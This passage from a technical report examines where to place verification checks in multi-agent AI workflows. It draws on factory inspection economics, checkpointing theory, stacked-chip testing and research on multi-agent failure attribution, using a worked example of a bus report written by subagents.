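Checking the chapters and the report is the cheapest of these plans. Comparing all 2⁹ = 512 combinations would show whether an uneven plan is cheaper still, but *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem and reuses the answers, takes much less work.

It works here because the rest of the network affects a page or chapter only through one number, the repair price at the next check downstream. Call this price s. For a page, a check costs $0.50 plus an average of $0.10 for repairs, or $0.60 in all. Leaving the page unchecked costs 0.1s. This gives three cases:

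- If the chapter has a check, s = 4. Leaving the page unchecked costs $0.40, so the check is not worth buying.
- If the next check is on the finished report, s = 12. Leaving the page unchecked costs $1.20, so the check saves $0.60.
- If there is no later check, s = 40. Leaving the page unchecked costs $4.00, so the check saves $3.40.

The same comparison for a chapter includes its three pages. If the report has a check, checking the chapter costs $2.20: $0.80 for the check, $0.20 for the chapter writer's errors (0.05 × $4), and $1.20 for the pages (3 × $0.40). Leaving the chapter unchecked costs $2.40: $0.60 for the writer's errors (0.05 × $12) and $1.80 for the pages (3 × $0.60), which now need their own checks. If the report has no check, checking the chapter still costs $2.20, but leaving it unchecked costs $3.80. The chapter is therefore worth checking in both cases.

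With a check on the finished report, the total cost is $6.20: $1.20 for the check, $0.60 for the final writer's errors and $4.40 for the two chapters. Without that check, the total is $6.40. The cheapest plan, even when uneven plans are included, is therefore to check both chapters and the report.

In general, let d be the average number of new errors at a point, k the cost of a check there and r the repair price there. The lowest cost for that point and everything upstream of it is

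V(s) = min{k + rd + ΣV′(r), sd + ΣV′(s)}

The sums run over the branches that feed the point, and V′ is the same function for each branch. The first expression is the cost with a check, and the second is the cost without one. Each point needs one comparison for every possible next check downstream, so this network needs 23 comparisons even if all the pages and chapters differ.

### When to check the pages as well

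A page check is worth its cost if

d > k/(s − r)

This is Deming's break-even ratio, with s − r as the extra cost of finding the error later. The break-even rate is 0.5/3, or about 0.17 errors per page, if the next check is on the chapter, and 0.045 if it is on the report. At 0.1 errors per page, a page check is therefore worthwhile only if the chapter goes unchecked.

A page with an unusually high error rate may need its own check even if the chapter has one. If one page contains 0.3 errors on average, leaving them to the chapter check costs $1.20, while checking the page first costs $0.80. With both checks in place, the chapter and its three pages cost $2.60 in total, the same as checking every page and skipping the chapter check. If two of the pages contain 0.3 errors each, checking every page and skipping the chapter check is cheaper, at $2.80 compared with $3.00 for checking those two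 pages and the chapter.

Page checks tend to replace the chapter check when many pages are bad. If all the pages get worse together, the switch happens at about 0.12 errors per page. Once every page has passed its own check, a chapter check can find only the chapter writer's errors, which are too rare to justify the check.

The chapter check is the better choice in the original example because one $0.80 check covers three pages and the chapter writer's work. Checking the three pages separately costs $1.50 and misses the chapter writer's errors. A higher fan-in increases this advantage if the chapter check's price and the cost of repairing an error stay the same. The two approaches cost the same with two pages per chapter, and each further page adds $0.40 under a chapter check or $0.60 under page checks.

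In practice, longer chapters probably take more work to check, and tracing an error through them is harder. Small increases in either cost would reverse the ranking. Page checks become the cheaper option if the cost of a chapter check rises from $0.80 to more than $1.00, or if the cost of repairing an error in a chapter rises from $4 to more than about $4.60.

The final check has an even narrower margin. When the chapters have checks, only the final writer's errors are left to find. Finding them before delivery saves 0.05 × $28 = $1.40, and the check costs $1.20. If the final writer made fewer than about 0.043 errors per report, the check would cost more than it saves. This assumes that the chapter checks miss nothing.

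The method also requires each output to have only one successor. If the page on winter range fed both chapters, an error in it could reach the report by two routes, each with different checks. A single repair price could not account for both routes, so the calculation would have to include the checks on both together.

### Why lines are easier than networks

On a serial line, a plan is a list of places to stop and inspect. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) used dynamic programming to find the cheapest plan, which again inspects either all items or none at each stage. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treated the choice as a search for the shortest route on a map, where each road joins one inspection to the next and its length is the cost of that part of the line. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*,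 extended efficient planning to lines that send faulty items back for rework. For a chain of agent steps that returns to its last verified state after an error, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula for the best interval between checks. In formulas of this type, the interval grows roughly with the square root of the resources a check uses. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved that even spacing is also best for learning which stage causes failures when all stages obscure the evidence equally. Where stages differ, the checks should be closer together in the parts of the line that obscure the evidence most. Emadi lists assembly among the operations that obscure it.

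*Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) explains that the number of undetected defects after a merge depends on the share of faulty items from every line that enters it. A planner who works forwards through an assembly network may therefore have to consider every combination of incoming fault rates. If three lines meet at a merge and each has ten possible fault rates, there are 1,000 combinations. The two-chapter report avoids this because its errors add together and each has its own repair cost.

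Mandroli and colleagues nevertheless regard assembly systems as easier to solve mathematically than other nonserial systems. Shetwan and colleagues list eleven papers on assembly, but Mandroli and colleagues class two of them as serial. Seven of the eleven assume that inspectors make no mistakes, so the research on assembly gives limited guidance for fallible verifiers.

Trying every plan soon becomes slow. Eighteen workstations already allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 all-or-nothing plans, and Shetwan and colleagues found this approach of limited use in most factories with more workstations than that. They developed a faster rule that finds an acceptable plan but doesn't guarantee the cheapest. For a workflow with five or ten possible checks, a computer can still compare all the plans if it can calculate the cost of each.

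### What checkpointing reveals about joins

Computer scientists have studied the related problem of where to place *checkpoints*. A checkpoint saves a task's output to permanent storage, so that a computer can reload it after a crash instead of repeating the task. Saving takes time, so the programmer has to decide which outputs to save.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Checkpointing Strategies for Scheduling Computational Workflows*, analysed this choice for task graphs. They assumed that crashes happen at random at a constant average rate and erase everything in memory. Each task uses the whole machine, so the tasks run one after another. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph:

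- In a *fork*, one task supplies several others, as an orchestrator does when it sends out instructions. The only choice is whether to save that task's output, and comparing two expected times settles it. The time needed for this calculation grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.
- In a *join*, several tasks supply one final task, as subagents do at a merge. Aupy and colleagues proved that choosing which outputs to save is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

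The join is hard because the unsaved outputs have to survive in memory until the final task finishes. A crash erases all of them, so the machine must complete all the unsaved work without interruption. If crashes occur at rate λ and the machine restarts immediately, completing an uninterrupted stretch of length W takes an expected time of

(e^(λW) − 1)/λ

With one crash per hour on average, one hour of unsaved work takes 1.7 hours to finish, two hours takes 6.4 and three hours takes 19.1. The value of saving one output therefore depends on how long the other unsaved tasks are in total.

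The proof uses this dependence. The *subset-sum problem* is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a target. Aupy and colleagues turned the numbers into task lengths and chose how long each save takes so that the expected time is lowest when the lengths of the unsaved tasks add up to the target. A fast method for placing checkpoints would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Ordering the tasks is easier, because a simple formula gives the best order once the programmer has decided which outputs to save.

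*On the complexity of scheduling checkpoints for computational workflows* gives a fast dynamic programming method for a single chain of tasks. It also proves that the problem is strongly NP-complete for workflows in general, meaning that it remains NP-complete even if all the numbers involved are small.

Checkpointing protects work from crashes, whereas inspection catches wrong outputs. A checkpoint saves an output without testing it, so it preserves wrong answers along with right ones. A crash is obvious immediately, but an error in a page can go unnoticed until a verifier or reader finds it. A crash also erases good work, while a wrong page leaves the other pages intact. The theorem for joins therefore does not prove that placing inspections before a merge is hard.

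It does help explain which inspection problems are likely to be difficult. In the one-merge model, if the orchestrator cannot trace failures, all the unchecked pages have to be right at once, just as all the unsaved tasks have to finish without a crash, so the value of checking one page depends on the other pages. In the two-chapter report, a wrong page needs only its own repair, and finding the best plan takes a few lines of arithmetic, even with three merges.

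### Choosing checks on a fixed budget

*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) studies how to spend a fixed budget on a group of cheap, unreliable agents. Each agent repeatedly moves its belief towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs, and some agents introduce errors. The operator can buy *correctors*, stronger models that each pull one agent towards the truth, and must decide which agents should have one.

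Itkin represents the connections between agents by a matrix L, known as the graph's Laplacian. For a set R of correctors, the model uses the matrix

M(R) = L + κI + W

Here κ is the strength of a common anchor that keeps the beliefs stable, and W contains the correctors' strengths. If g lists the errors agents introduce, the beliefs settle at values that differ from the truth by M(R)⁻¹g. Itkin measures the quality of a placement by the trace of M(R)⁻¹, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace falls as correctors join the group.

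A *greedy* method repeatedly adds the corrector that reduces this measure most per dollar. Itkin proved that the reduction is *submodular*, meaning that a corrector helps less when others are already in place. A version of the greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible within the budget. This version tries every starting set of up to three correctors, extends each greedily and keeps the best result.

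The number 1 − 1/e is easiest to understand when all correctors cost the same and the budget buys k of them. At any point, adding the k correctors of the best plan would close the whole gap between the current reduction and the best possible one. Because returns diminish, at least one of them alone must close at least 1/k of that gap. The greedy method picks the corrector that closes the most, so each purchase also closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k purchases, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is never more than 1/e.

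The guarantee covers only how much improvement the greedy method achieves with a given budget, not whether it can reach a target quality with close to the smallest possible budget.

The model can also be used to decide whether to buy a few strong correctors or many weaker ones. On a network where every agent is connected to every other, many weaker correctors are best if each additional amount spent on a corrector improves it less. Itkin found such diminishing improvements when models of different sizes had to identify the better-supported of two factual answers. Performance levelled off at about two billion parameters. When the task was to predict a program's output, small models performed at chance and larger ones improved rapidly, which can favour buying fewer, stronger correctors.

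However, Itkin's network differs from an assembly network because its agents all hold beliefs about the same question and influence one another repeatedly. Correcting a well-connected agent can therefore improve many others. In the bus report, each subagent supplies a different part and passes it on once. Even in Itkin's tests, the advantage of placing correctors on well-connected agents disappeared when the agents had full evidence and no longer relied on their neighbours.

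The 63% guarantee can still hold in an assembly network, for a different reason. In the two-chapter report, each error needs only one repair, and an earlier check makes that repair cheaper. Another check therefore saves less when existing checks already cover the same errors, so the savings are submodular too.

Suppose the council can spend only $2 on checks. Compared with having no checks, a check of the finished report saves $21 in repairs for $1.20, or $17.50 per dollar. A chapter check saves $12.60 for $0.80, or $15.75 per dollar. A simple greedy method picks the report check first, which leaves just enough for one chapter check. Together, those two checks save $23.80. Checking both chapters instead costs only $1.60 and saves $25.20. Trying every small starting set, as Itkin's version does, would find this plan.

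The guarantee can fail if the result is valuable only when every part is right and nobody can repair it later. Suppose a report has two pages, each wrong 90% of the time, and a check always leads to a correct page. Without checks, 1% of reports are right. Checking one page raises this to 10%, and checking both raises it to 100%. The second check adds ten times as much as the first, so a greedy method that judges each check by its immediate benefit may use the available checks elsewhere.

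## What have manufacturers found when parts can be tested before assembly?

Electronics makers can test most parts before joining them, and these early tests often, but not always, save money. Researchers calculated that a Hewlett-Packard plant could cut its inspection costs by leaving out some tests. For chips made from several pieces of silicon, testing each piece first is usually cheaper in cost models, because one bad piece can ruin the whole chip. Most of these results were calculated from factory data, not measured by comparing production before and after a change.

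### Circuit boards at Hewlett-Packard

*Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) studied a plant in Massachusetts that made about 50 types of circuit board for one line of products. The plant ran every test on every board. Managers estimated that inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost, and suspected they were testing too much.

Each board went through three tests:

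- The *in-circuit test* measures every component on the board separately. It finds missing components, short circuits and broken connections, and shows where the fault is. However, the readings are noisy, because neighbouring components affect them.
- The *functional test* simulates the board's working conditions and measures its outputs. It can find subtler faults, such as a poor solder contact, but needs more skilled staff, who may struggle to locate the cause. It cannot cover every working condition.
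- The *system test* examines the finished product after the boards are in place.

For the finished product, the in-circuit and functional tests are pre-merge checks, and the system test is an end check.

Chevalier and Wein sorted faults into six types and estimated how many of each type first become detectable at each test. They assumed that later tests can also detect any fault that an earlier test can. The detectable faults on a board arriving at a test are then those left over from earlier tests plus those that first become detectable at that test.

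They used dynamic programming, working backwards from the customer, to decide which tests to run and which readings to reject. If a repair costs r now and letting one more fault through to the next test costs v, the plant should reject a component when the probability that it is faulty exceeds r/v. For example, if a repair costs $10 now and a missed fault costs $100 later, the threshold is 10%. This rule applies Deming's break-even ratio to a single reading.

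About 55% of the components that failed the in-circuit test were good. These false alarms were expensive because diagnosis accounted for most of the repair cost, and technicians had to rule out every possible cause before they could call a reading a false alarm.

### Why the plant could not use the optimal policy

The plant did not have the data that the calculation needed. The quality of the boards that reach the functional test depends on which faults the in-circuit test has removed. Because the plant had always run every test, its records did not show what would happen if it skipped one. Getting that data would probably have required a separate experiment for each policy.

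The researchers also failed to measure the noise in the readings precisely enough. The plant took nearly 24,000 readings, testing 79 components on each of ten boards ten times on each of three machines, but the resulting estimates of variance could still be wrong by about 50% in either direction. Even if the estimated standard deviation of the noise is only 11% too high, a threshold meant to be set where a component has a 90% chance of being good can end up where the chance is only 20% to 40%.

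Chevalier and Wein therefore proposed a simpler rule, which sets the threshold at the point where a component is equally likely to be good or bad. They estimated that it would cut the cost of the in-circuit test by about 5% for one type of board. The measurements also showed that the test could not tell good inductors from bad ones, because noise varied more than the inductors themselves did for all four in the experiment.

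To decide which tests to run, the researchers kept the plant's existing thresholds and made two rough assumptions. Skipping a test would not change the number of false alarms at later tests, and each test would miss a constant share of the faults that reached it. They then compared all eight combinations of tests for three types of board:

| Board type | Tests in the cheapest plan | Reduction in inspection cost |
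|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | Functional only | 23% |
| 3 | Functional and system | 6.5% |

No test appears in all three plans. The second type of board can skip even the final system test, because that test found fewer faults on it than on the other types. The calculation treats each type separately, but a plant cannot skip the system test for only one board if the test covers several boards working together.

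The plant used parts of the method for about two years. Its engineers dropped the in-circuit test for several new boards, although managers had been leaning towards dropping functional tests. The engineers believed the changes saved a significant amount, but they could not separate their effect from that of other factors. Chevalier and Wein thought the plant would probably not have used the optimal policy even if they had found it, because it was too complex to compute.

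### Known good dies

A *die* is a small rectangle of silicon that carries a circuit. Manufacturers make many dies at once on a round wafer and then cut them apart. Some chips combine several dies, either in a stack or side by side on a base of wiring called an *interposer*.

A *known good die* is one that has passed a thorough enough test before assembly for the chipmaker to rely on it. Contracts often require this standard when one company makes the dies and another assembles them, according to *Test Impact on the Overall Die-to-Wafer 3D Stacked IC Cost* (Taouil, Hamdioui and colleagues, 2011).

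The standard matters because some joins are irreversible. *Optimizing Scan Test Economics Trade-Offs in Homogeneous 3D SICs via Cost Modeling* (Iaria, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a factory cannot easily remove a die from a stack without damaging it. One bad die therefore turns all the good ones in the stack into scrap. The lamp factory, by contrast, can unscrew a good head from a bad base.

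Taouil and colleagues distinguish four times to test a stacked chip:

- *Pre-bond* tests examine each die before stacking.
- *Mid-bond* tests examine a partly built stack.
- *Post-bond* tests examine the complete stack before packaging.
- *Final* tests examine the packaged chip.

In *Test-Cost Modeling and Optimal Test-Flow Selection of 3D-Stacked ICs*, Agrawal and Chakrabarty count 256 possible test plans for a stack of three dies, even when the final test is compulsory. The factory can test each of the first two dies at three points and the third at two, which makes eight yes-or-no decisions. Agrawal and Chakrabarty criticise earlier studies for comparing only a few hand-picked plans.

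### When testing before bonding pays

Taouil and colleagues compared eight test plans by simulation. In their standard case, a stack has five dies and about 18% of dies are faulty. Without pre-bond tests, only 36% of stacks would start with five good dies. Pre-bond and mid-bond tests together cut the total cost by 57%, compared with testing only the complete stack. Pre-bond tests alone cut it by about 54%.

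Testing before bonding was cheaper at every fault rate and stack size in the study, so the results don't include a break-even point, but we can estimate one from the study's prices. Let c be the cost of a die, t the cost of a pre-bond test, y the share of dies that work and n the number of dies in a stack.

If the factory stacks untested dies, a fraction yⁿ of the stacks contain only good ones, so the dies cost nc/yⁿ per good stack. If it tests them first, they cost n(c + t)/y. Damage during bonding raises both costs in the same proportion, so it does not affect the comparison. The two costs are equal when

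yⁿ⁻¹ = c/(c + t)

A wafer costs $2,779 and holds 1,278 dies, which is $2.17 per die, and a test costs 23 cents. The break-even fault rates are as follows:

| Dies in the stack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty dies at break-even | 9.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The true break-even rates are somewhat lower, because a bad die also wastes bonding work and later tests. Taouil and colleagues tried different stack sizes at a fault rate of 18%, and five-die stacks at fault rates from 10% to 70%. All of these cases are above break-even.

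An expensive package lowers the break-even rate further. Slides on chiplet design by Hempel, Ramamurthy and colleagues give sample costs for a chip with three dies. The silicon costs about $29 per die, testing a die costs about $1, and the package and interposer cost $35. At these costs, testing the dies first saves money if more than about 1.1% are faulty, and the assumed fault rate in the slides is about 13%.

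These results depend on the price of the test as well as the fault rate. Murphy, Abadir and Sandborn asked whether known good dies are always necessary, since fully testing bare dies may not always be cost-effective (*Economic Analysis of Test Process Flows for Multichip Modules*, 1997).

### How thorough should the early test be?

The all-or-nothing result is about how many items to inspect, not how thoroughly to inspect each one. For chips, moderately thorough inspection can be cheapest.

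In *CATCH*, Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025) modelled a processor made of 16 dies side by side. For an immature manufacturing process with many defects, total cost was lowest when the pre-assembly test caught 95% of faults. More thorough tests cost more than they saved. A test that caught only 50% led to the highest total cost, because so many assemblies became scrap.

Their formula for test results shows that a weak test can let faulty dies into most 16-die assemblies. If 30% of dies are faulty and the test catches half of them, 18% of the dies that pass are faulty, and only 4.5% of assemblies contain no faulty die. If the test catches 95% of faulty dies, 2% of those that pass are faulty, and 71% of assemblies contain no faulty die.

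A tester feeds a series of input patterns into a die, and the first few patterns catch most faults. Iaria and colleagues used six months of production data from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to look for the cheapest number of patterns to apply before stacking dies, assuming all later tests use the full set. The real product has only one die, so they simulated stacks of four and eight. They also tried a different set of patterns that targets the most likely faults first.

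| Dies | Tests between bonding steps | Patterns to apply, usual set | Saving | Patterns to apply, likeliest faults first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 54% | 3.1% | 8% | 6.1% |
| 4 | Yes | 55% | 3.3% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 4 | No | 56% | 3.2% | 16% | 5.7% |
| 8 | Yes | 56% | 3.4% | 16% | 6.1% |
| 8 | No | 56% | 3.2% | 23% | 5.2% |

Each saving is a share of total manufacturing cost, compared with applying every test pattern before stacking the same number of dies. With the usual set of patterns, stack height barely affects the best level of testing. When testing covers the most likely faults first, a factory can stop testing much sooner, but taller stacks and stacks that aren't tested between bonding steps need more early testing.

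### When joining damages good parts

A die that passes its pre-bond test can still break when the factory thins it or bonds it to another die. Taouil and colleagues assumed that 5% of good dies fail in this way and that 5% of the connections between dies are faulty. Under these assumptions, adding mid-bond tests to the pre-bond and post-bond tests lowered the total cost by 6.7%.

The best mid-bond test depends on what the factory has already checked. If it tested the dies before bonding, testing only the new connections midway is cheaper than retesting only the dies, partly because a connection test costs about a hundredth as much. Doing both is cheapest in the standard case, but retesting the dies isn't worthwhile if only 1% of them break during stacking. If the factory skipped the pre-bond tests, testing the dies midway saves more than testing the connections.

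Changing the order of assembly can also protect good parts. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) compares building a package around the dies (*chip-first*) with making the package first and then attaching the dies (*chip-last*). It recommends chip-last assembly because the factory can discard failed packages before attaching good dies. Suppose a chip uses four good dies worth $100 in total and a $20 package, 10% of packages fail, and each die bonds successfully 99% of the time. With chip-first assembly, a failed package wastes the dies, so a good chip costs $120/0.9 ≈ $133. With chip-last assembly, a failed package wastes no dies, and a good chip costs ($100 + $20/0.9)/0.99⁴ ≈ $127, ignoring the cost of bonding.

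Chip-last assembly works best if the factory can test the empty package, but this test is not always practical. Chip Scale Review (2021) reports that guaranteeing that an interposer works before assembly would require a highly complex and expensive test, because the interposer has so many fine connections.

### Which of these conditions hold for agents?

Most joins between agent outputs are reversible. The writer of the bus report works from copies of the five pages, so a bad merge leaves the originals intact. If one page is wrong and the orchestrator can tell which, a subagent can replace it and the writer can merge again.

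In this respect, the bus report is more like a Hewlett-Packard board than a stacked chip. The plant could repair any faulty board, and most of the repair cost came from finding the fault.

Some agent workflows contain irreversible steps. If the writer emails the report to the council as soon as it is finished, nobody can recall the copies that councillors have read. Payments and deleted files can be equally hard to undo. Subagents that edit the same files without saving earlier versions also cannot redo the merge. In these cases, the figures for stacked chips are a better guide, and the last check before the irreversible step is especially valuable.

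A chipmaker may need to retest dies after bonding because bonding can break them. Merging pages into a report does not damage the stored pages, although the writer can add errors to the report. If a page has passed a reliable check and has not changed since, checking it again after a failed merge reveals nothing new.

Verifiers, like factory tests, differ in what they can detect. A program can check that every distance in the bus report is in kilometres, but it cannot determine whether a study of another city's buses is relevant. A single detection rate per verifier hides these differences, so an operator could follow Chevalier and Wein and record a rate for each type of error. As with the test patterns for dies, a quick early check for the most common errors may be enough if a thorough check follows.

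Error rates are also hard to estimate for agents. If an operator always checks pages before merging them, it can't tell from its records how many errors the end check would catch on its own. This is easier to solve with software than in a factory, because the operator can run the same tasks with and without the early checks and compare the results.

However, somebody still has to establish which outputs were wrong. If the true error rate is about 2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,000 independent pages with known answers. The estimate may soon be out of date, because a new model can change the error rates of both subagents and verifiers. Similarly, the products at Hewlett-Packard's plant had changed so much after about two years that the inspection model was obsolete, and the plant had nobody to update it.

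## Which errors are visible only before a merge, and which only after it?

Checks before and after a merge examine different material and find different errors. A verifier of one page can compare it closely with its sources but can't tell whether it fits the other pages. That can be checked in the finished report, but by then the verifier may no longer have the evidence behind each page. The cost calculations for the bus report left out this difference. They assumed that an end check catches every error, so the only reason to check the pages first was to save money.

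All of these errors could occur in the bus report:

| Error | Check of one page | Check of the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| The range page gives a summer figure as the winter range | Visible, because the source is at hand | Visible only if the verifier reopens the source |
| The battery page relies on a manufacturer's brochure | Visible | Hidden if the writer leaves out the citation |
| The cost page assumes 60 buses and the charging page assumes 80 | Not visible | Visible if both numbers are in the report |
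| The cost page and the charging page both include the price of the chargers | Not visible | Visible if the report itemises its total |
| No page covers the new connection to the power grid | Not visible | Visible to a verifier who knows what the council needs |
| The charging page never reaches the writer | Not visible | Visible as a gap |
| The writer gives one model's range with another model's price | Does not exist yet | Visible if the verifier has the pages |

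Contradictions and double counting exist before the merge, but only between pages. A verifier could find them with a *joint check*, reading all five pages side by side before the writer starts. This avoids wasting a merge on pages that conflict, but it takes more reading than checking one page and comes too early to find the writer's own errors. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows quickly, since n branches produce n(n − 1)/2 pairs of outputs. Five pages form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190.

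### Errors that a merge can hide

The verifier of a page has a short text, one question the text should answer, and the sources the subagent used. These make it easy to find many errors that would otherwise be almost impossible to find.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. The next agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead, and counted five shared films when there were six. The final answer was a single number, and five looks as plausible as six, but a verifier with the table could have found the error by reading the first ten rows.

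An agent can also misread a correct result that it receives. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. A check of the program's output would have found no error, and a check of the answer alone could have missed it because both places are real. To find the error, a verifier needs both the original result and the next agent's version of it. The verifier of a merged report should therefore receive the branch outputs as well as the report.

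The risk increases when there are several merges in a row. A language model can summarise a text of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by *hierarchical merging*, which means summarising each section separately and then merging the summaries, in several rounds if necessary. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support. They gave the merging model relevant passages from the original document, either to replace the intermediate summaries or to use as evidence while revising them. On legal and narrative texts, both methods consistently produced better summaries than plain merging. The experiment did not test models that check summaries, but a verifier who sees only the summaries also lacks the evidence to spot an unsupported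 claim.

Merging can also remove doubt. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, the later agents in a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another, agents that criticised one another's views abandoned a correct minority view. These single cases show how such errors happen but not how often. In the bus report, the range page might say that one small study found a winter range of 180 km, and the writer might shorten this to "the buses travel 180 km in winter". The report would then present the range as an ordinary fact, and only a verifier of the range page would see how weak the evidence is.

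### Errors that appear when the parts meet

Software gives the clearest evidence of errors between parts, because a computer can merge two programmers' changes and test the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. When they finish, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so compatible solutions always exist.

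Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways, but didn't significantly improve the success rate.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what their code does. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for the others. Such plans help agents avoid editing the same lines. In one task, however, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the parameter values their code should use. Their changes merged without a conflict, but the combined program failed.

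In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. This decline is steeper than it would be if each agent's feature failed independently and nothing else could go wrong. In that case, the rate for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four.

One possible explanation is that any two features can clash. Suppose each feature is right with probability a, and each pair fits together with probability b. Two agents then succeed with probability a²b, three with a³b³ and four with a⁴b⁶, because four features form six pairs. Values of a = 0.885 and b = 0.875 match the success rates for two and three agents and predict 28% for four, close to the actual 30%. With so few tasks, this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

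The success rates come from tests of the merged code, so they don't show how many failures a separate test of each agent's work would have caught. They also depend on an end check that is unusually good at finding incompatible parts, because people had written tests for every feature. There is no ready-made test for whether a bus report is coherent.

### How often failures arise between agents

The largest count of such failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The researchers applied it to 1,642 records of runs from seven agent systems.

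Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures. However, 13.2 percentage points of this come from agents whose actions did not match their own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The other types of misalignment, such as ignoring another agent's input, account for about 19% of the failures.

These proportions don't measure how many errors only an end check can find, because a verifier who examines each agent's output can catch some misalignment, and some design problems become visible only in the combined result. In many of the systems, agents with different roles also work in turn, not in parallel. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may have changed.

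*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links the groups to three places to check for errors, which are the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for the joint output. It also notes that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the whole.

An end check can also miss these problems if it tests the wrong thing. Cemri and colleagues think it is inadequate for a final check to cover only low-level properties, such as whether a program compiles. When they added a check of the overall objective to one system, its success rate improved by 15.6%. Checking the bus report's spelling, citations and units would not reveal that it never compares electric buses with the diesel buses they would replace.

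### Tracing a failure back to its branch

Agent researchers call localisation *failure attribution*. They usually try to identify the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent responsible for it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, with 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best for finding the exact step was right in only 14.2%.

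Newer methods are much better at finding the step. Deng and colleagues' method builds a graph of which steps used which earlier results. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the graph and asks a language model to choose the decisive error. The following table compares it with one of the 2025 methods, which gives the model the whole record at once. Both use GLM-5.2, a 2026 model.

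| Test set | Method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural failures | Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, natural failures | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, injected errors | Whole record at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, injected errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The results for injected errors are probably too optimistic for real workflows. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Each run therefore has a known cause. Even the older method finds the exact step in 70% of these runs, compared with 18% of the natural failures. (The step can be right more often than the agent because the two scores cover different numbers of runs.)

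With natural failures, it may be debatable which agent is at fault. If the range page gives a wrong figure and the writer ignores a clear warning about it, correcting either agent would have kept the error out of the report. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark with expert labels from several perspectives.

In a workflow with parallel branches, naming the correct agent matters more than naming the exact step, because the agent determines which branch the orchestrator should repeat. At 72.3% accuracy, the orchestrator would send the wrong subagent back to work more than one time in four, so tracing still falls well short of the perfect accuracy that policy C assumes. Errors in the bus report may be easier to diagnose than those in these test runs, because each page has its own subject. A wrong winter range almost certainly comes from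 the range page or the writer, and comparing the page with the report shows which.

Subtle errors are often the hardest to trace. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that narrows a failed run down to a list of suspicious steps before making a final choice. Across 869 failed runs, that list still contained the true error only 42.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random list of the same length.

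Guo and colleagues examine how each agent used the information it received. Mapping which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but checking selected handoffs for misreadings and unsupported claims raised the share of runs in which the exact step at fault was found by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In three sets of runs, checking 13% to 23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them.

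Tracing also depends on what the system recorded. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poor diagnosis can result from a weak method or an incomplete record, and the score alone doesn't show which. An orchestrator can avoid an incomplete record by keeping every page, its sources and the instructions used to produce it. If the writer also notes which page each statement comes from, a verifier has far less to search.

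### Agreeing on the interfaces before the branches start

Some errors between branches become visible before the merge if the orchestrator first specifies the shared details in an *interface contract*, which states what each branch must deliver and which assumptions it must use. In a factory, a drawing does this. If the drawing gives the diameter and pitch of the screw that joins a lamp's head to its base, each line can test its own part with a gauge, without waiting for the other.

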